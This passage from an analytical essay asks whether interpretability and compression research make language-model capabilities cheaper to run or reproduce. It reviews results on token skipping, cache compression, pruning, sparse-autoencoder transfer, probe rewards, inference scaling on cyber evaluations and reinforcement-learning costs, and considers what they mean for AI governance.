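2. A small language model scores the importance of each token in the reasoning. Numbers and equations tend to score highly, and words like "so" and "since" score low.
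3. The researchers delete the lowest-scoring tokens, keeping between 50 and 100 percent of the text.
4. They train the model on the shortened reasoning, together with a number that says how much of it remains. A user can later set that number to choose a length.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-14B went from 313 reasoning tokens to 181 and lost less than 0.4 points of accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B lost more, falling from 86.2 to 82.5 percent accuracy with 30 percent fewer tokens and to 78.2 percent with 47 percent fewer. On harder problems from MATH-500, removing 42 percent of the tokens lowered accuracy from 48.6 to 40.2 percent.

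TokenSkip easily beat two simple alternatives, but both are weak baselines. Asking Llama to use half as many words shortened its reasoning on GSM8K by only 11 percent, and cutting the reasoning off at half its usual length reduced accuracy to 7 percent. A fairer comparison would be to train the model on reasoning shortened by another method. Xia and colleagues tried something close to this when they asked GPT-4o to trim the reasoning, and the results were better than with their own scoring model. They rejected GPT-4o as too expensive for large datasets.

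Zhang and colleagues include TokenSkip among the applications of mechanistic interpretability, but it barely qualifies. Its importance scores come from a separate classifier that was trained on labels from GPT-4 and reads only the text, not from the model that does the reasoning. An alternative score based on a language model's confidence in each token worked less well. TokenSkip's success therefore shows that written reasoning contains redundant words, but gives very little evidence about what happens inside the model.

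Newer models also reason more briefly without token skipping. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27 percent. In December, GPT-5.2 at a low effort setting needed about 5 million. This reduction is far larger than TokenSkip's, but comparing different models doesn't isolate the effect of any one technique.

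### Skills that an average hides

A compressed model can keep its score on one test and fail another. Xiao and colleagues tested four methods on Llama-3-70B, each with half of the usual cache, using three tests with short inputs. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, MBPP tests programming, and MT-Bench rates conversation out of 10. One of the methods, StreamingLLM, applies the technique from the attention sink research to every head. Two others, H2O and TOVA, discard tokens based on how much attention the tokens receive.

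| | MMLU (%) | MBPP (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 79.38 | 47.85 | 8.93 |
| DuoAttention | 79.35 | 47.09 | 9.14 |
| TOVA | 79.15 | 36.09 | 7.96 |
| H2O | 79.26 | 32.12 | 7.16 |
| StreamingLLM | 77.46 | 5.57 | 5.41 |

All four methods look nearly harmless when tested only on MMLU. StreamingLLM lowers the model's MMLU score by less than 2 points but removes almost all of its ability to write programs. A multiple-choice answer is very short, so the model has few chances to need the information it has discarded, whereas a program depends on details that appeared many tokens earlier.

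In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) looked for the same problem inside a model. They used GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters, and a task whose circuit earlier researchers had mapped. The model reads that Mary and John go to a shop and that John gives a drink to someone, and it has to supply the name "Mary". A circuit of 26 attention heads is mainly responsible for the answer, and some of those heads copy the right name into the output. The unpruned model chose the right name 94.8 percent of the time.

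Faumi and Sumanathilaka then removed 30 percent of the neurons by magnitude. All 26 heads were still there, but accuracy fell to 17.7 percent, far below the 50 percent expected from guessing between the two names. The copying heads still worked, but most of their attention had moved to John. Removing 30 percent of heads at random left accuracy at 36.4 percent. The model with fewer neurons had the better perplexity despite its lower accuracy, at 74.6 compared with 140.1.

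The damage also depended on the task. A second task asked for a year later than a given one, and the original model answered correctly 94 percent of the time. Removing 30 percent of heads by magnitude left 66.1 percent accuracy on this task, compared with 51.4 percent on the names task. Removing 30 percent of neurons by magnitude left only 0.2 percent accuracy.

These results are a good reason to test individual skills, but they don't show that someone checking only perplexity would have accepted a broken model. Perplexity rose from 11.5 to 74.6, which would alarm anyone who checked it. Faumi and Sumanathilaka also didn't retrain the model after pruning, which might have repaired some of the damage, and GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards. Their explanation is uncertain too, because they say in their methods that they removed the neurons with the smallest weights, but later attribute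 the failure to the loss of the largest ones.

Researchers have found a similar problem with token skipping. *Not All Tokens Are What You Need In Thinking* (2025) reports that models compressed with TokenSkip can lose the ability to end their reasoning properly, which would wipe out the savings from using 40 percent fewer words per step. The paper promotes a rival method, but Xia and colleagues had not tested TokenSkip on models with very long reasoning, where such a failure would be most expensive.

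Readers can also mistake a saving in memory for a saving in time. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of the gap between a compression method's theoretical memory savings and its actual speedup. On Llama-2-7B, for example, DuoAttention shrinks the cache almost fourfold but makes generation at most 2.18 times as fast.

### How the savings compare with general compression

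The experiments above include several reasonably fair comparisons, and they don't support the strong claim that general compression methods beat methods based on insight. That claim was one way to extend the bitter lesson reply to cost. Plain 8-bit quantization failed on a 13-billion-parameter model where a method that protected the outliers succeeded. The advantage of protecting them grew with model size, the opposite of what we would expect if the claim were true. Wanda also beat magnitude pruning when neither method retrained the model.

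Xiao and colleagues compared two ways of choosing attention heads on the same passkey data, and the general approach of training α values was clearly better than selecting heads by their attention patterns. But the training relied on an earlier finding that many heads can work with only attention sinks and recent tokens, which provided a useful alternative to full attention. When Xiao and colleagues offered only the initial tokens or only the recent ones as the alternative, training identified the important heads much less well.

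A defender of the reply can fairly object that most of these facts are not deep insights. A list of dimensions with large values is a simple statistic, and so is the size of a weight times its input. Engineers can collect such numbers without knowing what any part of the model means.

Retrieval heads are harder to dismiss. Wu and colleagues started with a hypothesis about what certain heads do, tested it by switching them off, and suggested that the result might help compress the key-value cache. Two members of their team then worked on DuoAttention, so the finding clearly influenced it, but it is less clear whether DuoAttention needed that influence. FastGen, an earlier method, already sorted heads by their attention patterns to save memory, and Xiao and colleagues took the idea for DuoAttention's trainable α values from research on pruning image networks. Someone could have combined the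 two without knowing about retrieval heads, though perhaps later.

General methods have often saved more. Grouped-query attention cut the cache fourfold in the move from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3-8B, although a developer has to build it in before training. Storing the cache in 4 bits instead of 16 also shrinks it about fourfold, and works on a model that has already been trained. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year, and attributes this to distillation, shorter reasoning, better inference software and cheaper hardware. It adds that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and that benchmarks tend to overstate their capability. None of the papers on these four mechanisms makes the most important comparison, which is with a distilled model that costs the same to run.

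A small, specific saving can still be useful when a larger, general one exists, because people can often use both. Xiao and colleagues combined DuoAttention with 8-bit parameters and a 4-bit cache on Llama-3-8B. A single 80-gigabyte processor could then hold 3.3 million tokens, 6.4 times as many as without any of these methods. The 4-bit cache accounts for most of that increase, but someone who already uses one can still nearly halve its size by sorting the heads.

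## Checking findings that make a capability cheaper to reproduce

Someone who quantizes a model already has it, whereas reproduction helps people who have neither the strong model nor the budget to train one, and who want a cheaper model to acquire its skill. Ordinary distillation already does this well. Meta's open-weight Llama-3.1-8B solves 32.3 percent of MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a copy of it on the written reasoning of its own much larger model, R1, and that copy solves 94.0 percent. Both figures come from Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*.

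An interpretability method for copying skills has to do better than distillation or light fine-tuning (a little further training) of the same starting model. The comparison is easy to get wrong because, as with DistilBERT, the follower's costs don't include training the stronger model.

### Moving reasoning with a sparse autoencoder

Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025), in *Resa*, used a sparse autoencoder, the tool for finding features in a model's activations, to move reasoning ability from a source model to a target model:

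1. The source model reads questions with their correct final answers but no reasoning in between. The researchers train a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct the activations of one middle layer, using at most 32 of 65,536 directions at a time.
2. They freeze the autoencoder and insert it into the target model, so that all later layers work from its reconstruction. They then train *low-rank adapters*, which are small matrices added to the model's frozen weights, to bring the model's predictions with the autoencoder close to its predictions without it.
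3. They remove the autoencoder and keep the adapters.

The target was R1-Distill, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had also distilled from R1. The first source was R1-Distill after extra reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training rewards successful attempts. It came from the same team's earlier paper, *Tina* (Wang, Asilis and colleagues, 2025).

R1-Distill averaged 41.2 percent on six mathematics and science benchmarks, and the version trained with reinforcement learning averaged 48.2. Resa averaged 47.3 for about $1 of computing and 20 minutes of training. Plain fine-tuning on the same questions and answers lowered the average to 39.0.

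Wang and colleagues then used R1-Distill as its own source, so that no better model was involved at all, and the average was 48.1. They conclude that the reasoning features were already latent in R1-Distill and that their method brings them out. That may be right, but the gain could also have little to do with reasoning features. When the team counted such features in each layer and applied the method to 26 layers in turn, the best result came from a layer with none. The layer with the most, five, did worse. (The team argues that the two patterns do match across broad groups of layers.)

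The plain fine-tuning control doesn't settle this. It trains the model to answer without reasoning first, which could easily damage a model that relies on writing out its reasoning, whereas Resa trains the model only to match its own predictions. A more informative control would insert an autoencoder with scrambled directions and train the adapters the same way.

Autoencoders trained on little data are also unreliable evidence of what a model contains. Ghosh and Mathai (2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with reference autoencoders trained on 500 million tokens in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. For one type, on a 2-billion-parameter model, only 2 percent of features strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29 percent after 50 million. Resa's question set has about 33,000 items, or 3 to 5 million tokens at 100 to 150 tokens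 each, so another training run might well produce a mostly different list of "reasoning features".

The scores are noisy. Two of the six benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so a single problem moves either score by 3.3 points. While training one Resa model on a second dataset, the team saved ten versions. The versions' average scores ranged from 40.9 to 49.0, and the paper's headline table gives the highest. Using the mean of the ten, 44.6, reduces the gain over R1-Distill from 7.8 points to about 3.5.

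*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) raises another doubt about the target Resa was trying to match. It retested several models that other teams had made by applying reinforcement learning to R1-Distill, and most showed no significant improvement. These included STILL-3, whose training questions Resa used. DeepScaleR, trained on a larger set, was the clear exception. If reinforcement learning on the STILL questions adds little, then a cheap method that matches it has reproduced only a small improvement.

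### One cost ratio, counted both ways

Wang and colleagues claim that Resa cuts training costs more than 2,000-fold. At $1 per model, that implies a comparison with a training run that cost over $2,000. Their earlier paper, *Tina*, provides a much cheaper baseline. It used low-rank adapters for the reinforcement learning itself, on the same starting model and kind of hardware. The run that produced Resa's first source model cost $59.

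| What the comparison counts | Resa | Light reinforcement learning | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features from the $59 model, counting only Resa's own training | $1 | $59 | 59x |
| The same, counting the $59 model too | $60 | $59 | none |
| Features from R1-Distill itself | $1 | $59 | 59x |
| The same, against the best *Tina* model | $1 | $8 | 8x |

When the cost of the source model is included, the first version of Resa costs slightly more than the model it copies and scores slightly lower. The self-sourced version avoids the cost of a source model, so it does save money if its score is reliable. But the best *Tina* model, trained on a smaller set of questions, averaged 50.6 and took $8 of training to reach its best point. The self-sourced version saves $7 compared with that model, a difference that would be hard to notice next to the $4 to $17 typically budgeted in the two papers for evaluating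 one set of models.

Every row also leaves out the cost of R1 and of the distillation that produced R1-Distill. Suppose, for illustration, that these cost $1 million. Light reinforcement learning then costs $1,000,059 in total and Resa $1,000,001, a ratio of 1.00006. A newcomer doesn't have to pay the million, because DeepSeek released the weights, so the last step does cost them only $1. But that isn't the price of a reasoning model, because ordinary distillation had already supplied nearly all of the skill.

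### Steering a base model towards its reasoning version

To find out what a reasoning model has learned that its *base model*, the version before reasoning training, lacks, Venhoff and colleagues tried to reproduce the difference in the base model. They first trained a very small autoencoder, with 5 to 15 directions, on sentences from the reasoning model's written reasoning. Each direction corresponds to a kind of step, such as checking an intermediate result or backtracking. For each kind, they then trained a steering vector that pushes the base model towards making that step.

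When answering a question, the base model and the reasoning model each predict the next token. If they agree, the system keeps that token. If they disagree, the system uses the autoencoder to identify the kind of step from the reasoning model's activations, then adds the matching vector to the base model's activations. The base model then generates the token. The table gives results on MATH-500 for four of the nine pairs.

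| Base model | How the reasoning version was trained | Base (%) | Steered base (%) | Reasoning version (%) | Gap recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 82.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 59.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distillation from R1 | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation from R1 | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 14.8 |

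Across three mathematics tests, steering recovered about 76 percent of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning and 11 percent for distilled ones. In the models trained by reinforcement learning, it changed only about 5 to 12 percent of tokens. Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while distillation gives it new ones.

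The controls are good. In two of the reinforcement learning pairs, choosing the kind of step at random cut the recovery from about 77 percent to between 20 and 28 percent, and replacing the vectors with random ones made the base model worse. The autoencoder is also far more stable than a large one. Five training runs with different seeds found matching directions 93 percent of the time. The conclusion about distillation is less secure because, as the researchers acknowledge, a low recovery might only mean that the vectors were poor. They also tested only mathematics.

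This method does not make reasoning cheaper. The reasoning model has to process every token, so the user must run two models to get an answer that is usually less accurate than the reasoning model's own. Training the vectors also requires the reasoning model's output, so anyone able to pay for the method could use the reasoning model directly.

The finding could still save money in another way. If the base model already has the skills, a very small change to its weights might bring them out. Venhoff and colleagues cite an earlier study in which rank-1 adapters, the smallest kind, recovered 73 to 90 percent of reasoning performance. For a weight matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, such an adapter has 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million, and the finished model runs without a second model beside it. But researchers were already doing this kind of light fine-tuning before the steering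 experiment, which only helps explain why it works.

### Choosing training data by its features

Sparse autoencoders can also help pick the examples that teach a model most. In *Follow the Features*, Swift and Psounis (2026) run a language model and an autoencoder over a dataset and rank the features by how they activate across it. They select examples that strongly express the highest-ranked features, adjusting the selection to keep it varied, and then fine-tune a model on just 100 examples.

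This did about as well as two existing selection methods, GRAPE and S2L, and which of the three did best depended on the model and dataset. In one setting, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the 100 examples scored 1.59 percentage points higher than the same model trained on the full Alpaca dataset. That score combines a rating of the model's answers with results on standard benchmarks. The model trained on the full dataset scored higher on the benchmarks alone.

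Training on 100 of Alpaca's roughly 52,000 examples cuts the number of training examples about 520-fold, but the selection method first has to read the whole dataset. Running a model over a text takes roughly a third of the computation of training on it. If the selecting model is as large as the one being trained, the first use therefore saves at most about two thirds of the computation needed to train on the full dataset once. Later uses take very little computation, because the same 100 examples can train other models without repeating the selection. The method also depends on a stronger model, since an OpenAI model wrote most of Alpaca and the examples were therefore already distilled.

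Simple methods of selecting data are strong competitors. *H-MSAE* (2026), which selects examples by sparse concepts drawn from whole conversations, notes that picking the longest responses can work well. That rule needs no autoencoder and costs almost nothing. *Less is Enough* (2026) generates new examples to cover features that a dataset lacks. This could help someone who has too little data to select from, but they have to pay for a language model to write the examples, and the result depends on how good that model is.

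### Internal features as a training reward

Reinforcement learning is cheapest when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics. Checking a biography for invented facts takes a strong model with web search, and that model may have to check many claims in each biography. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) replaced most of that checking with probes, which read a model's activations.

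The researchers worked with Gemma-3-12B, an open-weight model from Google, and about 20,000 questions that invite long factual answers. Google's stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the factual claims in Gemma's answers and searched the web to check them. The researchers trained one probe to find such claims and another to predict whether Gemini would judge them false. When the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to maintain, retract or correct it. Two more probes, also trained on Gemini's judgments, scored the retractions and corrections to provide the reward. The probes read the activations of the original Gemma rather than the one in training, so the model couldn't get a higher score just by changing its own activations.

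The trained model was 58 percent less likely to make false claims than the original, with no loss on standard benchmarks. That figure includes the effect of probes that ran alongside the model and prompted it to correct itself, so someone who downloaded only the trained weights should expect a smaller improvement. Scoring with a probe cost about a ninetieth as much as scoring with Gemini.

The ninetyfold saving applies to each reward after the probes exist. Suppose one Gemini verdict costs 1 unit, the probes need 10,000 verdicts to learn from, and their own training costs nothing. These numbers are illustrative:

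- *10,000 rewards.* Gemini costs 10,000 units, and the probes cost 10,000 + 111. There is no saving.
- *100,000 rewards.* The probes cost 11,111 units instead of 100,000, a ninefold saving.
- *1 million rewards.* The probes cost 21,111 units instead of 1 million, a 47-fold saving.

The saving approaches 90 only in very long training runs. This is also distillation, since a small classifier is trained to reproduce Gemini's judgement. Prasad and colleagues report that the probes compare well with asking Gemma to judge itself in words. A comparison with a small conventional judge model trained on the same verdicts is a harder test. Prasad and colleagues argue, plausibly, that probes should need fewer verdicts because Gemma already represents something close to factuality and the probe only has to find it.

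Of the four methods, this one is the most plausible example of interpretability making something cheaper. It relies on information inside the model, it replaces an expense that grows with training, and its users need the stronger model only at the start. Goodfire's announcement post, *Features as Rewards*, presents the work as the company's first concrete demonstration of using interpretability to guide training.

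The experiments on all four methods used models of at most 32 billion parameters. They don't establish whether any large developer uses the methods in production, and a developer that did might not announce it. Goodfire has written about collecting activations from a trillion-parameter model, which feature-based training at that size would require, but training with those activations would take much more work. Developers openly use distillation, for example to make the R1-Distill models.

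### Writing the model by hand

All these methods borrow from a trained model. Lucius Bushnaq's standard would remove that dependence, because it requires being able to write a model about as good as GPT-2 by hand. In *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, he expects researchers to find unknown algorithms for handling language inside trained models. He compares this to the fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies and was also once unknown. Researchers could show that they understood the language algorithms by writing a decent language model in Python.

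Success would lower the cost of reproduction more than anything above. Once someone published the program, others could reach that level of performance without a teacher, a dataset or a training run. The program might also be cheaper to run if much of what a trained network computes turns out to be unnecessary.

Such a finding could also raise the frontier, as the fast Fourier transform (the source of the *n* log *n* in H3 and Hyena) illustrates. For a signal of a million samples, it takes about 2 × 10⁷ multiplications, some 50,000 times fewer than the roughly 10¹² the direct method takes. People used it to do old calculations with less computation and to attempt new ones that had been out of reach. Similarly, a lab that knew the algorithms behind GPT-2's abilities could build them into a new model from the start, then use its whole training budget on what they don't cover.

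This second effect depends on what researchers find. If a language model runs on a modest number of general algorithms, knowing them could improve much larger models. If it is instead an enormous collection of special cases, the handwritten program would be hundreds of megabytes of rules and tables that reproduce only GPT-2, much like the knowledge-based systems in Sutton's histories. That program would still count as a cheaper copy, but it would be of little use to a frontier lab.

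Current work is far from either outcome. The circuit researchers mapped for the names task in GPT-2 small covers only one type of sentence. The methods in this section fail Bushnaq's test completely, because what they produce can't generate text without the trained network. Resa produces a set of adapters, and the steering experiment produces at most 15 vectors. A more realistic first target would be one of the TinyStories models, which have as few as one or two layers and write simple children's stories. But the one-layer model's plots don't stay consistent, so a complete account of it might explain grammar without explaining how larger models stay coherent.

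## When savings are spent on a higher frontier

A developer that halves the cost of running its models can keep the savings or run twice as much computation for the same money. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that AI companies put all their efficiency gains in training into smarter models, and that these gains usually lead them to spend more because greater intelligence is worth so much to them. Developers can also use inference savings to improve their models, either by giving a model more computation per problem at the same price or by letting it practise more during reinforcement learning, where much of the cost of training is inference.

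### More computation per problem

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, worked with the security company Irregular to measure how success at hacking tasks changes with the number of tokens a model may use. Their paper, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, reports tests with budgets of up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. For about 8 percent of the tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

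AISI's *More compute, more capability* covers more fields. It defines a model's *time horizon* as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that the model completes 80 percent of the time.

| Test | Tokens allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Short hacking tasks, leading models | 2.5 million, then 50 million | Time horizon rises from about 2 hours to 14 |
| Software engineering | 1 million, then 10 million | Performance rises by about 25% |
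| Humanity's Last Exam (hard academic questions) | 1 million, then 5 million | Performance rises by about 22% |
| "The Last Ones" (multi-step network attack) | Up to 100 million | No model finishes with less than 30 million |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | Usual budget and above | Every model levels off within its usual budget |

"The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. AISI thinks performance would probably keep improving with more than 100 million tokens. The simulated networks are small and undefended, so real targets may be much harder.

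In the first row of the table, using 20 times as many tokens made the time horizon 7 times as long. If a power law holds between those two points, doubling the tokens multiplies the horizon by about 1.6. A compression method that halved the price of a token would then extend a 2-hour horizon to about 3 hours for the same money.

Spending savings on more tokens doesn't necessarily raise the frontier. AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so a determined user could already buy more. A saving raises the peak only if something prevents the largest spender from buying more, such as the total cost of searching thousands of programs for flaws, or a longer input that won't fit in memory. On a single hard problem, cheaper tokens mainly help people with less money.

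The gains also flatten, and older models stopped improving at smaller budgets than newer ones. AISI finds that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, such as by running code, and help little when feedback is weak. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports a similar difference within computer security. Success at attacking rises steadily with spending, but the strongest models get close to their best performance at defending after about 20 tool calls.

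### Cheaper practice in reinforcement learning

During reinforcement learning, the model generates several attempts at each problem and must generate new ones after each update, so every training step includes a round of inference.

*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which writing the attempts took roughly 70, 85 and over 90 percent of the time for each step. Its own measurements, with shorter answers, were 49 and 58 percent. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84 percent for a coding model and 91 percent for a mathematics model with answers of up to 16,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, the share was over 95 percent.

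Suppose writing attempts takes 70 percent of the cost of a run, and a compression method halves that part:

- *New total cost:* 0.30 + 0.70/2 = 0.65, a reduction of 35 percent.
- *Multiplier:* 1/0.65 = 1.54, so the same budget pays for 1.54 times as much reinforcement learning.
- *Upper limit:* even if attempts were free, the multiplier would be 1/0.30, or about 3.3.

*Each Prompt Matters* (2025) used 8-bit numbers to write attempts, which cut the time for that step by 30 percent and total training time by nearly 20 percent. This is close to the 21 percent we would expect if that step took 70 percent of training time.

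The effect on a model's whole training budget also depends on how much of that budget goes to reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, note that DeepSeek-R1-Zero used only 3.75 percent as much compute for reinforcement learning as for *pretraining*, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. A 35 percent saving on reinforcement learning would have stretched the total budget by about 1 percent. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, writes that xAI's Grok 4 reportedly used roughly equal amounts of compute for the two stages. With an even split, the same saving would stretch the total by about 21 percent.

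### What the extra training buys

Khatri and colleagues spent over 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) measuring what more reinforcement learning achieves. They describe performance with an S-shaped curve that approaches a ceiling. At a compute budget *C*, the fraction of the possible improvement that a model has reached is

1 / (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*B*),

where *C*mid is the budget that gives half the improvement and *B* determines how steep the curve is. Take *B* = 1 for illustration. At *C*mid, a 1.54x multiplier raises the fraction from 50 to 61 percent. At ten times *C*mid, it raises it only from 91 to 94 percent. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the plateau usually appears late, far beyond what most developers with limited compute can reach, so for them a saving still buys a noticeable improvement.

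Many of the changes that Khatri and colleagues tested made training more efficient without raising the performance ceiling much. Using a larger model did raise it, and more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer increased the estimated ceiling from 52 to 61 percent of problems solved. The arithmetic result makes it harder to expect quantization to raise the frontier, because quantization saves money by making the numbers less precise.

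OpenAI's charts for its reasoning model o1 allow a rough comparison between using more compute in training and using more on each problem. According to Epoch AI's account of Ord's reading of the charts, 100 times as much inference compute raised the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 20 to 80 percent, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it from about 33 to 66 percent. At those slopes, doubling the tokens per problem would add about 9 points, and 1.54 times as much reinforcement learning would add about 3. Epoch AI warns that the charts have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis, and that better training methods can make the slope for reinforcement learning much steeper.

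### Savings that do not reach the frontier

The largest developers may already have an equivalent method. Gholipour and colleagues compare 80 ways to make this kind of training cheaper, such as starting new attempts before the slowest ones finish or having a small model draft tokens for the large one to check. Suppose a lab has already cut the cost of attempts to a quarter. Attempts then make up 37 percent of its costs instead of 70, and halving their remaining cost gives a multiplier of 1.23 instead of 1.54. The lab gains nothing if the new method removes the same waste as one it already uses.

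A method can also work on easy tasks and fail on the hardest ones. Reinforcement learning normally assumes that the model being trained wrote the attempts it learns from. If a compressed copy writes them instead, it assigns slightly different probabilities to each token, and these differences build up over a long answer. Xi, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Jet-RL*, wrote attempts with 8-bit numbers while training the model in 16-bit. This worked as well as using 16-bit numbers throughout when answers were under 4,000 tokens, but accuracy collapsed after 20 training steps when answers could reach 16,000 tokens. Using the same 8-bit calculations for both writing attempts and training fixed the problem, but total training was then only 1.16 times as fast for a model with 8 billion parameters.

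Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had the same problem with a compressed key-value cache in *Sparse-RL*. Their correction discards any attempt containing a token whose probability with the full cache is less than a ten-thousandth of its probability with the compressed cache. It then reweights the tokens in the remaining attempts. The table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B with a compression method called R-KV, which reduced cache storage by 39 percent.

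| | Average of seven tests (%) | GSM8K, school mathematics (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 40.4 | 81.6 | 7.3 |
| Trained with full cache | 53.1 | 91.0 | 14.5 |
| Compressed cache, no correction | 45.1 | 88.0 | 8.8 |
| Compressed cache, corrected | 51.4 | 91.5 | 12.5 |

The corrected model lost nothing on GSM8K, but on AIME it lost 2 points of a gain of about 7. With another compression method, SnapKV, the average fell to 48.5 percent and the AIME score to 10.2. That loss might be acceptable in a cheap tutor for school mathematics, but not to a lab trying to set records in difficult mathematics. DuoAttention, which sorts attention heads by whether they retrieve old information, would probably need a similar correction, because it also makes the model write from an incomplete cache. However, *FP8-RL* (2026) reports that 8-bit numbers made writing attempts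 up to 44 percent faster, and that standard corrections kept learning comparable to 16-bit training.

Finally, something other than computation may limit the model. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model learns from the differences between its attempts at the same problem, so if all of them fail, it learns nothing from that problem. A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries has a 1.6 percent chance of at least one success in 16 attempts and a 3.2 percent chance in 32. Using less computation per attempt helps such a model by allowing more attempts, but it doesn't help a model that has no chance of solving the problem.

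Good training data can also run short. Ord suggests that a lack of high-quality text may have slowed the gains from larger pretraining runs. Cheaper inference may ease this shortage, because a model can write many proofs or programs and keep the ones that pass a check. His example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which repeatedly trained its network to imitate its own play with search. The finished network reached a professional rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. Ord cautioned in October 2025 that nobody had yet seen a lab use this method successfully with language models.

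### Gains from outside the base model

Governments and AI companies mostly try to manage risk by testing a model before release and adding safeguards to it. This *model-level governance* assumes that training largely determines what a model can do. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* that this approach becomes less effective as more progress comes from sources other than training. Nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind and two at GovAI. They distinguish between *inference gains* (from more computation per problem), *systems gains* (from tools and software built around the model) and *asset gains* (from restricted resources such as classified data).

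Their example of an inference gain is a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters that matched OpenAI's larger o3-mini by generating many answers and repeatedly combining them. An example of a systems gain is Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger and became the first such agent to find a previously unknown security flaw. A developer can't anticipate every combination of such methods and tools before releasing a model.

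Ord makes a related point about laws that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, such as the 10²⁵ operations in the EU AI Act. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations might use 10,000 times as much inference to perform like one trained with 10²⁷. A compression method that made inference ten times cheaper would cut the cost of this from 10,000 to 1,000 times the original cost of a query. Ord doesn't think regulators should necessarily abandon such thresholds. With current techniques, performance often plateaus however much inference is used, and the most capable models will probably still be trained with a lot of compute.

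Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that the base model still limits what inference and tools can achieve. They accept that model-level governance remains relevant, but reply that more people can reach a dangerous level of capability even if the best systems don't improve. They also describe a shift towards testing what an actor with given resources could get a model to do in a given time. Compression changes the result after release even if the model itself stays the same.

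### How much this weakens the bitter lesson reply

Cheaper inference can raise peak capability through reinforcement learning, because the developer pays for the model's attempts out of the training budget. If an interpretability finding makes attempts cheaper at the largest budget *B* without making them worse, the developer can train for longer with the same money. Unless the model has already reached its ceiling, its performance improves, so *g*(*B*) > *B*, which the premises of the bitter lesson reply rule out. Those premises seemed compatible with cheaper inference because a training curve doesn't include the cost of answering users. A defender of the reply therefore can't accept that interpretability will make inference much cheaper and still treat cost as irrelevant to the frontier, unless they show that the savings don't carry over to the largest training runs or that the effect is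 small.

There is a good case that the effect on the frontier is small. Ord cites an Epoch AI estimate that the compute used to pretrain language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. If the largest training budgets keep growing at that rate, a one-off 2x multiplier is worth log 2/log 5 = 0.43 years of growth, about five months. The 1.54x multiplier is worth about three months, and only if reinforcement learning makes up the whole budget. A multiplier from interpretability would also be one of many, since Amodei says that every frontier company regularly finds its own, often around 1.2x, sometimes 2x and occasionally 10x.

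This argument assumes that spending will keep growing quickly. Ord thought in 2025 that growth in pretraining compute had already slowed, though he didn't know by how much. If the largest budgets only doubled each year, the same 2x multiplier would put a developer a year ahead of where its spending alone would take it.

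## How fast cheaper capability spreads, and how much interpretability adds

A saving matters less to people who are trying to catch up if their costs were about to fall anyway. A finding that halves the cost of a capability puts them two months ahead if that cost is already halving every two months, and eight months ahead if it is halving every eight. Published estimates differ by about that much. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites a range of 3x to 60x a year for the fall in training compute needed for a given capability. Some of that spread is error, and some comes from researchers measuring different things.

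### Training compute

The 3x figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the pretraining compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is 2.7x a year, which people usually round to 3x. Epoch AI gives a much wider interval of 1.5x to 64x a year, based on updated data. The 2024 study covers only pretraining, so it misses any gains from later stages such as reinforcement learning.

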